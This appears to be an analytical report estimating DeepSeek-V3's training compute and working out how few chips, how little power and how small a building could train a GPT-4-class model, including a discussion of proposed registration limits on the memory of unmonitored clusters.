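V3 also takes its attention and expert layers from DeepSeek-V2, which needed about 10^24 FLOP. Adding V2 brings the total to about 1.5 times the compute of the final run, towards the low end of the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues estimated for other developers. This total is a lower bound, because companies seldom describe their failed experiments and because it leaves out the compute for filtering the training text.

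The 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, about two and a half hours on the full cluster, look especially incomplete because DeepSeek built part of the post-training data with other models. These were an early version of its R1 reasoning model and separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, which it had to train first. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, also believe that some of V3's data came from OpenAI's models. If so, some of the computing behind V3 took place in other companies' data centres.

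Buying the machines costs far more than renting them for the training run. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion for roughly 50,000 Hopper chips, or $32,000 per chip. At that average, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $65 million, more than ten times the headline rental figure.

Estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet conflict. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated it at 50,000 chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The rest were presumably H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the fleet would be equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, which were in several places.

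DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a lower figure in a meeting with investors. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July 2026 (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he put the company's capacity at 20,000 H100-equivalents. *DeepSeek* (2026), an article on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net, reports that he said most of it had arrived in the previous month or two.

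That would leave fewer than 10,000 before the summer of 2026, which contradicts Patel and colleagues' estimate. Liang may have been leaving out High-Flyer's share, and a founder raising money has a reason to stress how little compute he has. The cluster that trained V3 was probably a fifth or more of the company's chips by his numbers, and about 8% by Patel and colleagues'.

DeepSeek does not think two thousand chips are enough for its next models. According to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, Liang estimates that China is 6 to 18 months behind the United States and blames most of that lag on limited computing power. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described a planned site for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators. Liang counts about four of Huawei's 950 chips as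 equal to one GB300. By that ratio, the site would have around 50 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of V3's cluster.

### Reinforcement learning on 512 chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by further training V3 with reinforcement learning. It published the compute only later that year, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for 198 hours. It then used 5,000 chip-hours to create example answers and trained R1 on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. By EPRI's figures, the 512 chips would draw about 0.8 MW with cooling.

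R1 scored much higher than V3 on problems that need long chains of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, V3 scored 39.2%, R1 79.8% and OpenAI's o1 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, V3 scored 59.1%, R1 71.5% and o1 75.7%. R1 improved much less on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, and scored 30.1% against o1's 47.0%. A small cluster can thus improve an existing model's reasoning, but it adds little to the model's knowledge.

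Patel and colleagues argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek did not disclose R1's compute because the number would show it had more chips than it admitted. The number it later published was small, which weakens that guess but doesn't disprove it. The cost table omits DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which it used A100s. It also omits V3 itself, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out. Outside estimates of V3's cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, depending on how much of the company's spending they include.

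Transferring the reasoning ability to other models took even less compute. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 example answers totaling about 4.3 billion tokens and trained several existing open models on them for two or three passes. Training the largest, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, took at most 5.4×10^21 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the compute for V3's pre-training. 64 H800s would finish this training in two and a half days at the speed V3's chips achieved.

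### How far V3 departs from the trend

Many people took V3 as proof that frontier training had become cheap. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that a developer could now train a model that was frontier-class by 2024 standards for less than $6 million. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that this level of capability was supposed to need clusters closer to 16,000 GPUs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3.

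Most of that gap comes from the compute used per token. The two models trained on about the same number of tokens, but Llama needed 9.8 times as many FLOP for each one. Differences in chip speed and running time explain only the remaining factor of about 1.1. DeepSeek's engineering kept its restricted H800s roughly as productive as Meta's H100s, which is impressive, but the saving came from sparse activation. Meta had chosen to use every parameter for every token, so the comparison with Llama favors V3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released three months before V3, is a fairer comparison. It took about 1.6 times as many FLOP per token as V3, which beat it on most tests. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* likewise describes V3 as extremely good per FLOP compared with its peers.

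Patel and colleagues argue that V3 fits an existing trend. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, or as much as tenfold according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and note that the GPT-4o version in the comparison was already seven months old. The figures here are consistent with that. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used 5.4 to 6 times less compute than the reference run, a fall of about 2.7 times a year. That is slightly below the range of three to ten times a year that seems most defensible for GPT-4-class models, but V3 is also better than GPT-4, so the fall at equal capability must have been faster. People were surprised mainly that a Chinese company with restricted chips achieved this and that it published its calculations.

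V3 is on trend, which supports the claim that the facility is shrinking, because the trend is toward smaller facilities. V3 used 19 times fewer chip-days than the reference run on A100s. Lower compute accounts for a factor of about 5.4 and faster chips for about 3.6. Over 90 days instead of 57, the same work would need about 1,300 H800s and 2.1 MW, a tenth of GPT-4's estimated 22 MW. Unlike the projections from peak speeds and trend lines, V3 is a run that DeepSeek completed, and it used hardware that Nvidia had already superseded when the model came out.

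The final run clearly understates the compute DeepSeek needed, because finding out which techniques worked took a fleet several times larger. A developer copying the published recipe could skip most of those tests, but would still need engineers able to make the recipe run and training text of similar quality, which DeepSeek did not release. For that developer, the compute used in the final run plus perhaps 20–50% for tests and mistakes is a fair first estimate.

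That allowance increases the budget more than it increases the size of the facility, because experiments can run on the same chips before the final run, or on rented machines elsewhere. Each of DeepSeek's small test models would have occupied 256 H800s for about two days.

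## Can a longer training run replace a larger cluster?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in 57 days, but it could have used far fewer chips if it had been willing to wait longer. The sizing formula multiplies the number of chips by the running time, so a given run needs a fixed number of chip-hours. With half as many chips, the run would take twice as long.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 320 H800s, or 40 servers, could have done the work in one year, and 160 could have done it in two. At EPRI's 1,500 watts per chip, plus a tenth for cooling, the 320-chip site would draw about 0.5 MW, of which the servers would use 0.4 MW.

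V3's chips averaged 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s, and the table uses the same speed for the reference run. Counting the attention step in full would raise the speed and lower the reference run's chip counts by about an eighth.

| Run | Length | H800 chips | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 days | 2,048 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 year | 320 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 years | 160 | 0.3 |
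| Reference run | 90 days | 7,600 | 12 |
| Reference run | 1 year | 1,900 | 3.1 |
| Reference run | 2 years | 930 | 1.5 |

Stretching the reference run from 90 days to a year cuts the power it needs by a factor of four, about as much as four years of improvement in computing per watt would. The total energy, and so the electricity bill, stays about the same.

Developers have used longer training runs in place of larger clusters. According to Epoch AI's table of run lengths, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B with slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3, but over 180 days. Its cluster therefore averaged about a third the speed of DeepSeek's.

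Small clusters also waste less time on communication. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. In tests on 32 to 4,096 chips, the largest cluster kept about 80% of its ideal speed-up, so a small one would need about a fifth fewer chip-hours. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports training five small Romanian models on four H100s in a total of 59 days, at about 45% of the chips' 16-bit peak. At that speed, the four chips would need about 60 years to pre-train V3, even if they could hold the model.

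### How long developers train

Epoch AI's table has six models above 10^25 FLOP, and all six training runs lasted between 89 and 104 days. GPT-4 took 95 days, Llama 3.1 405B took 89 and xAI's Grok 3 took 90. Grok 3 used about 32 times as much compute as Mistral Large, the smallest of the six, yet its run was two weeks shorter. These developers increased compute by adding chips rather than training for longer.

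Some runs have lasted longer, but most of them used less compute. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days, and OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, took 296 days.

In a separate analysis of the largest language models, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It projects that runs will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. But most of the growth in the table came before GPT-4. GPT-3's run took 15 days, and the largest runs have stayed near three months since 2023. To meet the projection, developers would have to train for about three times as long as xAI trained Grok 3. Recent runs at smaller developers have also been much shorter than nine months. Apertus took about three months, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days of pre-training on up to 512 A100s.

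Deadlines seem to explain the three months better than any technical limit does. The Korean company Upstage had 480 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), it chose a model size to fit those limits, around 10 billion active parameters. With a year, the same chips could have trained a model with about four times as many active parameters. The Swiss centre that hosted the Apertus run assigned extra chips to it to meet release deadlines.

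Competition limits how long the leading companies can train a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI ruled out a larger run for GPT-5 partly because it would have taken too long. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and a larger model would have needed months of pre-training followed by post-training.

Chips also lose value during a long training run. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a chip should be worth about a quarter less after one year and 45% less after two. A company with many uses for its chips gives up a lot by committing them to one model for a year or two. A developer short of cash may still prefer the longer run, because 320 H800s would cost about $10 million, compared with $65 million for V3's cluster.

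### When waiting beats starting

Another drawback of a very long run is that methods improve in the meantime, so a developer who started later could finish earlier on the same chips.

Suppose a run started today would take *T* years on a given cluster, and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After a wait of *s* years, the run takes only *T*/*g*^*s* years, so the developer finishes after

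**s + T / g^s**

years. Each extra bit of waiting adds to the first term and reduces the second. At the start, the second term falls by *T* × ln *g* years per year of waiting. Waiting therefore pays if *T* × ln *g* is more than 1, or

**T > 1 / ln g**

With *g* at 3, the limit is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. With *g* at 10, it is 0.43 years, or just over 5 months. A developer facing a longer run finishes soonest by waiting to start until the run would take only as long as the limit. The best wait is ln(*T* × ln *g*) / ln *g* years.

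| Run if started today | Compute falls | Best wait | Run after waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3× a year | 1 month | 11 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 10× a year | 4.3 months | 5.2 months | 9.6 months |
| 2 years | 3× a year | 8.6 months | 10.9 months | 19.5 months |
| 2 years | 10× a year | 8.0 months | 5.2 months | 13.2 months |

The limit is soft. For the one-year run with *g* at 3, delaying the start by the best amount of time brings the finish forward by less than two days.

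Delaying the start of training can also shrink the cluster. Someone with two years to produce a model as good as V3 could run 160 H800s the whole time. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, 106 chips are enough if training starts after 13 months. If it falls tenfold a year, about 20 are enough with a longer wait, although they might not have enough memory to hold the model.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. It finds that any calculation that would take more than 26 months (18/ln 2) on a computer bought today finishes sooner if the researcher waits and then buys a better computer.

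In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) reached the same formula by working out how to get the most compute from a fixed budget by a fixed date. The longest sensible run was 3.6 years if only hardware improved, 1.2 years if algorithms improved too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grew. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware. The two rates add inside the formula, so the limit is 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. With a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms, it would be 4.6 months.

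The calculation should include hardware improvement only if the developer has not yet bought the chips. For a site limited by its power supply, the relevant rate is the improvement in computing per watt, which is about 40% a year and gives nearly the same limit.

Actual runs last about three months. This is shorter than all of these limits except those for the fastest rates of progress, so the gain from waiting probably isn't what keeps runs short.

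The argument assumes that a developer cannot adopt better methods partway through a run. Hardware is fairly easy to change, since the developer can save the model and resume on other chips. Changing the training recipe is harder, but Upstage has done something close to it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that started from selected weights of its 102-billion-parameter predecessor. Upstage kept the tokenizer and the number and width of the layers, but changed the attention method and the number of experts. If transfers like this preserve most of the benefit of the compute already used, a patient developer should start at once and upgrade along the way.

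The calculation also assumes that the progress measured by *g* comes from other people's work. A developer who can read published methods and download open models gets much of that progress without using any chips, while one working in isolation gets only what its own experiments produce. A developer who rents chips has the opposite incentive to one who wants a small site. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the renter should wait as long as possible and then rent many chips briefly.

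### Failures and mistakes in a long run

Chips fail at a roughly constant rate, so a smaller cluster that runs for longer has about as many failures as a larger one over the same number of chip-days. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 0.5 per thousand chip-days. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup on the cluster that trained Solar Open, counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s, or about 0.6 per thousand. The two rates are close, though the counts don't cover quite the same events.

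At those rates, a run of V3's size would suffer 55 to 70 failures, or about one a day on 2,048 chips and one every five to seven days on 320 chips. Each failure usually stops the whole job, so it wastes less chip time on a small cluster. In Lablup's data, the median recovery took 3.3 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with automatic restarts. Sixty failures at 3.3 hours each would take about 200 hours, which is 15% of a 57-day run but 2% of a year-long one.

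A small cluster still needs spare machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job. Operators often did this because the machine had slowed down, and one slow server holds back all the others. Chips can also return wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed six of its interruptions on this. At Meta's rate, a run of V3's size would have about one such interruption, though undetected errors could do more harm.

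Mistakes in the training recipe waste more time than broken chips. When Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra run diverged for the second time, the company went back about a trillion tokens, a twentieth of what the model finally trained on. Losing the same share of a year-long run would set it back 18 days. A wrong choice of data or architecture that shows up only in the finished model would waste the whole year, in which a developer with three-month runs could have tried four times. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast cited by Transformer that experiments are essential before a company commits to a long pre-training run, because it has to be sure of its algorithms first.

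These disadvantages matter most to a company trying to be first, and much less to a developer who wants a capability that others already have, follows a published recipe and has no rival to beat. That developer knows the recipe works, and a model finished a year late is still as capable as planned. The main remaining disadvantage is that outsiders have more time to notice the site.

### The research before the run

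Research is harder to spread over a longer period than the final training run, because it consists of many runs and the results of one round determine what to try in the next. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts the length of a leading training run at about three months and the time between leading models at one to two years. Research takes up much of the difference, although some research overlaps with training.

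A cluster of 2,048 chips can train eight of DeepSeek's small test models at once, in about two days. A cluster of 320 can train only one at that speed, so a round of eight tests takes 16 days. Ten rounds, each depending on the last, would take nearly three weeks on the large cluster and more than five months on the small one.

Developers who have to find their own methods do far more than ten rounds. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, based on stock-market filings, are 22.6% and 12.3%. If the final run kept a cluster busy for one year, all the research and development computing would take that cluster more than four years at MiniMax's share and about ten at OpenAI's.

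Those multiples are probably too high for a single model. The spending covers several models and research that never produced a model, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in FLOP is smaller than the gap in dollars. Denain and Wu expected companies further behind the leaders to need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

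A developer copying V3's recipe, with 20–50% more compute for tests and mistakes, would need 14 to 18 months on 320 H800s. To finish within a year, it would need about 380 to 480 chips and 0.6 to 0.8 MW of power.

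## How few chips can train a large model at all?

A training site needs enough chips to hold the model and its working data in memory, and links fast enough that the chips don't spend most of their time waiting for each other. These requirements set a minimum size for the site, however long the developer is willing to wait. Counting only chip-hours, if 320 H800s can train DeepSeek-V3 in a year, then 32 could do it in ten, but 32 H800s don't have enough memory for the model and its working data.

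### What has to fit in memory

During training, the chips' memory holds the weights, the gradients, the data kept by the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into adjustments), and the activations. The gradients take up one number per weight. AdamW, the optimiser DeepSeek used, adds two more, a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. The chips store activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

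According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek kept weights and gradients in FP32, at four bytes each, and the two running averages in BF16, at two bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per parameter:

**671×10^9 parameters × 12 bytes ≈ 8 TB**

An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so V3 needs at least 101 of them. DeepSeek used 2,048, about 20 times that minimum.

Activations also take up memory. Their size depends on how much text the chips process at once, so software can reduce them by cutting each batch into slices and adding up the gradients. It can also discard some activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. DeepSeek recomputed activations for its normalisation layers and part of attention, which it says slowed training only slightly. The fifth column of the table reserves a quarter of the memory for activations and buffers, but that fraction is a guess.

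| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips joined by fast links | Chips to hold V3 | With a quarter set aside | Chips to hold 1.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H800 | 80 | 8 | 101 | 135 | 270 |
| GB200 | 186 | 72 | 44 | 58 | 117 |
| GB300, Rubin | 288 | 72 | 28 | 38 | 75 |

The last column uses GPT-4's reported size. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model that size takes up 21.6 TB of memory, slightly more than the 20.7 TB in one Vera Rubin rack. V3 would use about 40% of the rack's memory.

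Shorter number formats could bring the figure below 12 bytes, but with some risk. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra run diverged after Nvidia summed the output layer's gradients in BF16.

### Four ways to divide the work

When a model is too big for one chip, the developer can divide the work by data, by layer, within a layer or by expert. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe what the chips exchange under each method. With a split by data, groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model combine their gradients once per step. With a split by layer, chips pass activations forward and errors back. With a split within a layer, chips combine partial results in every layer. With a split by expert, chips send tokens to the chips that hold the experts that will process them.

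Large runs combine several of these splits, and engineers put the one with the most traffic on the fastest links. On DeepSeek's cluster, each training step covered 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens, and took about 20 seconds. Between layers, 7,168 numbers represent each token. The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how much traffic different splits create. The last row shows a split that DeepSeek avoided.

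| Split | Data each chip sends per step | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| By data, two copies | up to 5 GB | 0.1 s |
| By layer, 16 stages | 13 GB | 0.3 s |
| By expert, 64 chips | 310 GB | 6 s |
| Within a layer, 8 chips | 1,500 GB | 30 s |

The expert row works as follows. V3 has 58 layers with experts. In each, a token crosses the network to as many as four servers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Assuming the backward pass moves as much data as the forward pass, the traffic per token is

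**58 layers × 2 passes × 4 servers × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 10 MB**

A training step on 63 million tokens sends about 630 TB over the network, or 310 GB for each of the 2,048 chips. Each chip's InfiniBand link carries 50 GB/s, so this takes about 6 seconds. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the same step requires 7.7×10^15 FLOP per chip, which takes 4 seconds at the H800's 8-bit peak and 8 seconds at its 16-bit peak. Communication therefore takes about as long as computing, in line with DeepSeek's estimate.

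Splitting within layers would have been worse. Even over the H800's NVLink connections, at a usable 160 GB/s, 1,500 GB takes 9 seconds.

Interconnects still cause problems for the largest models. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, writes that pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared public clusters had seemed infeasible, partly because of the interconnect.

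### Bigger memories and bigger groups of chips

Zhao and colleagues write that models' demand for memory has been growing by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory has grown by less than 50%. Chipmakers have responded by mounting more memory beside each processor. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) presents a roadmap in which Hopper has six stacks of memory chips, Blackwell eight and the planned Rubin Ultra twelve.

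They have also made the links faster. Each A100 could exchange 600 GB/s with its neighbours, counting both directions, each H100 900 GB/s and each Blackwell chip 1,800 GB/s. The roadmap gave 3,600 GB/s for the next generation, but Nvidia now lists 3,000 for Rubin, about 1.7 times Blackwell's speed. These links now join groups of 72 chips, up from 8. Tirumala and Wong present the larger group mainly as a way to run very large models quickly for users, so developers of training clusters got much of the benefit as a by-product.

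The minimum cluster of 101 H800s fills 13 servers, which need a network between them. DeepSeek spread V3's 64-chip expert group over eight servers, but the group would fit in one GB200 rack, where each chip can send 900 GB/s. This would remove most of V3's communication problem. Even if the software sent every token to its eight experts separately, which doubles the traffic, communication would take 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 3 seconds for the arithmetic at the GB200's peak speed.

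On Rubin, the 28-chip minimum takes up less than half a rack, so the site needs no fast network between racks. The site would draw about 0.1 MW with cooling, compared with 0.17 MW for the 101 H800s.

### When memory sets the limit

The memory floor matters only to a developer who is willing to train slowly enough to reach it. To see how slowly, divide the training compute (six FLOP per active parameter per token) by the speed of the smallest cluster that can hold the model (at 12 bytes per parameter). The model's size cancels out, which leaves

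**run time = active share × tokens × memory per chip / (2 × speed per chip)**

where the active share is the fraction of the parameters that the model uses for each token. A developer who needs to finish sooner than this has to buy more chips anyway, and those chips bring enough memory with them.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token. At the 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s that its chips achieved, the training run would take about three years on 101 H800s, the fewest that can hold the model. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. It fits on 61 chips with 80 GB each, but Meta's 30.8 million chip-hours spread over 61 chips would take 58 years. Memory therefore doesn't determine how few chips can train a dense model like this one.

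Marin 535B-A23B is a more extreme case than V3. An open research project that began at Stanford started training it in August 2026. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion (4.3%) are active. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports a plan to train it on 18.75 trillion tokens, or about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, over three months on 11 GB200 racks. Half a rack could hold the model and its training data, but the run would take more than five years at the planned speed per chip. The project chose 11 racks for speed, which gives it about 23 times the minimum memory.

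On newer chips, the memory floor becomes the limit at shorter training times, because chip speed has grown faster than memory. Rubin has about 2.4 times the H100's 8-bit speed per gigabyte of memory. If Rubin chips reached the same 17% of their 8-bit peak as DeepSeek's H800s, 28 of them would finish V3's pre-training in about 15 months. A developer willing to train for a year and a half could therefore come close to the floor with Rubin chips, but would need far more H800s than the floor.

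Better methods can also make memory the tighter limit. Using fewer tokens or fewer active parameters reduces the compute needed, but the memory requirement falls only if the total number of parameters does too. A developer who waits for methods to improve and then trains on about 20 H800s would have 1.6 TB of memory, enough for about 130 billion parameters. This plan works only if someone has by then matched V3's capability with a model a fifth of its size.

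That is plausible for some abilities. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's older 72-billion-parameter model on the Artificial Analysis index, and it needs about 0.4 TB of memory, which fits on five H800s or two Rubin chips. For models of that size, the floor on chip count practically disappears, but it remains for models that have to store a lot of facts, since these need many parameters.

### Moving data off the chip

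A server's general-purpose processor has its own memory, which is slower than the AI chips' memory but cheaper and larger. Keeping some of the data needed for training there is called offloading, and it works best for data the chips rarely use. DeepSeek kept an extra running average of V3's weights in processor memory to estimate the finished model's quality early, and says this took no additional time.

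The optimiser's two averages and the FP32 master weights are also good candidates for moving off the chips, because the chips need them only once per step. Moving them removes 8 of the 12 bytes per parameter. The chips still need the gradients, which take the other 4 bytes, and a working copy of the weights, which takes one more in FP8. At five bytes per parameter, V3 would fit on 12 Rubin chips, before counting activations.

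Offloading appears to slow training only slightly. In a Vera Rubin rack, each processor has up to 1.5 TB of memory and serves two accelerators over a link of 1.8 TB/s, or about 450 GB/s per accelerator in each direction. Moving the 5.4 TB of offloaded data onto 12 chips would take about one second, and moving it back would take another. With V3's batch size, a training step on so few chips would last more than six minutes, so the transfers would add about half a percent. This estimate uses published link speeds, which real software would not reach, but even transfers that took several times longer would add only a few percent. Offloading slows a small site proportionally less than a large one because the small site's training steps are longer.

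Offloading the weights or gradients slows training more, because the chips use them for every slice of the batch. Reading V3's 8-bit weights once would take the 12 chips about 0.12 seconds, roughly as long as they need to process 20,000 tokens. To avoid waiting on these transfers, the chips would have to process much larger slices, which need more memory for activations.

Offloading this far gains little for V3. Twelve Rubin chips running at 17% of their peak speed would need almost three years to finish pre-training, so speed is again the limit. Offloading this far is more useful to a developer whose chips are short of memory for another reason, such as a legal limit.

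### Sites joined by slow links

All of this assumes the chips share one building. If a run can be spread over many sites with ordinary internet connections, each site could be much smaller.

Splitting the training data across machines and exchanging gradients at every step would be far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model of V3's size would take 8 days. At that rate, V3's roughly 235,000 steps would take 5,000 years.

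A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for many steps before they combine their changes. In its developers' tests, sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six, though nobody has tested that.

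The largest model trained this way as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, a seventh of V3's pre-training and a fortieth of the reference run. Each site trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its parameter changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). This cut each upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

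Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B was a few points behind on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was much less capable than GPT-4, so the result is good evidence that the method works but only weak evidence that it can produce a GPT-4-class model.

Every Covenant site held the whole model. The organisers expected each site to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and even then the software had to swap data in and out of processor memory to make the model fit. Splitting the training data among sites does not reduce the minimum memory each one needs. For a model like V3, each site would need 101 H800s or 28 Rubin chips, or fewer if it offloaded some data to processor memory.

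Splitting the model by layer avoids this. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, each holding one of the model's seven stages. The software compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. The system was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre, although machines joined or left it more than 1,200 times. The run used about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the reference run.

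*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion parameters, split by expert, over the internet on 16 separate 48 GB chips. It reports results about as good as a central cluster's with similar data and compute.

Whether such methods would work for V3 depends mainly on the compression. Passing its 14.8 trillion training tokens from one stage to the next within a year takes about 54 gigabits per second in each direction. Compressing the data a hundredfold cuts this to about 0.5 gigabits per second, which a good fibre connection can carry. Larger models have an advantage, because widening a model increases the computing per token faster than it increases the data passed between layers.

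If eight sites each held an eighth of V3, each would need about 1 TB of memory, or 13 H800s. To finish training in a year, each would need 40 H800s, or about 60 if the method lost as much efficiency as it did for the small model. Since compute rather than memory would then determine the size of a site, adding more sites would make each one smaller, and in principle a site could shrink to a few chips. The evidence for this comes from models with less than a fiftieth of V3's parameters, and nobody has shown that a hundredfold compression leaves a much larger model unharmed.

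### A cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an international agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

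Adding the memory limit matters most for chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. The computing limit alone would have allowed 50 A100s, with 4 TB of memory in total, but the memory limit allows only 16. Covenant's sites would have needed registering under the computing limit alone, since each had eight B200s, which do about as much arithmetic as 20 H100s.

At 12 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds a model of about 107 billion parameters. A group of unregistered sites could still train something like Covenant-72B by keeping a full copy of the model at each site and dividing the data among them, but for V3 they would have to split each copy across at least seven sites. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. Those estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates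 published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

The cap counts only accelerator memory, so offloading weakens it. With the optimiser's data and the master weights in processor memory, a site just under the limit could hold about 250 billion parameters instead of 107 billion. V3 would still be too large for one site, but three could hold it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a memory limit might be enough. If it were not, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but that would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

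## How small could a facility for a GPT-4-class model be today?

A developer in late 2026 could shrink the site by keeping GPT-4's recipe and buying newer, faster chips, or by copying a recipe that reaches GPT-4's level with less compute. The two changes are easier to apply one at a time. A more speculative method projects the yearly fall in training compute forward to the present. Every run below lasts 90 days unless otherwise stated, and every building takes up 200 square metres per megawatt.

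### GPT-4's recipe on newer chips

At the speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3, the reference run needs about 7,600 H800s or 2,450 GB200s.

Nvidia advertises a larger speed-up for the GB200, four times the speed of the H100, which would cut the number to 1,900 GB200s. It projects a further factor of four for Rubin, which would reduce the number to between 475 and 610 chips, depending on which GB200 figure one starts from.

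| Chip | Chips | Facility power (MW) | Building (m²) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 25,000 | 22 | 4,400 | outside estimates of GPT-4's run |
| H800 | 7,600 | 12 | 2,400 | speed achieved in V3's training run |
| GB200 | 2,450 | 4.9 | 980 | speed measured by Nvidia in a short test |
| GB200 | 1,900 | 3.8 | 760 | Nvidia's claim |
| Rubin | 475–610 | 1.5–2.3 | 300–460 | Nvidia's projection |

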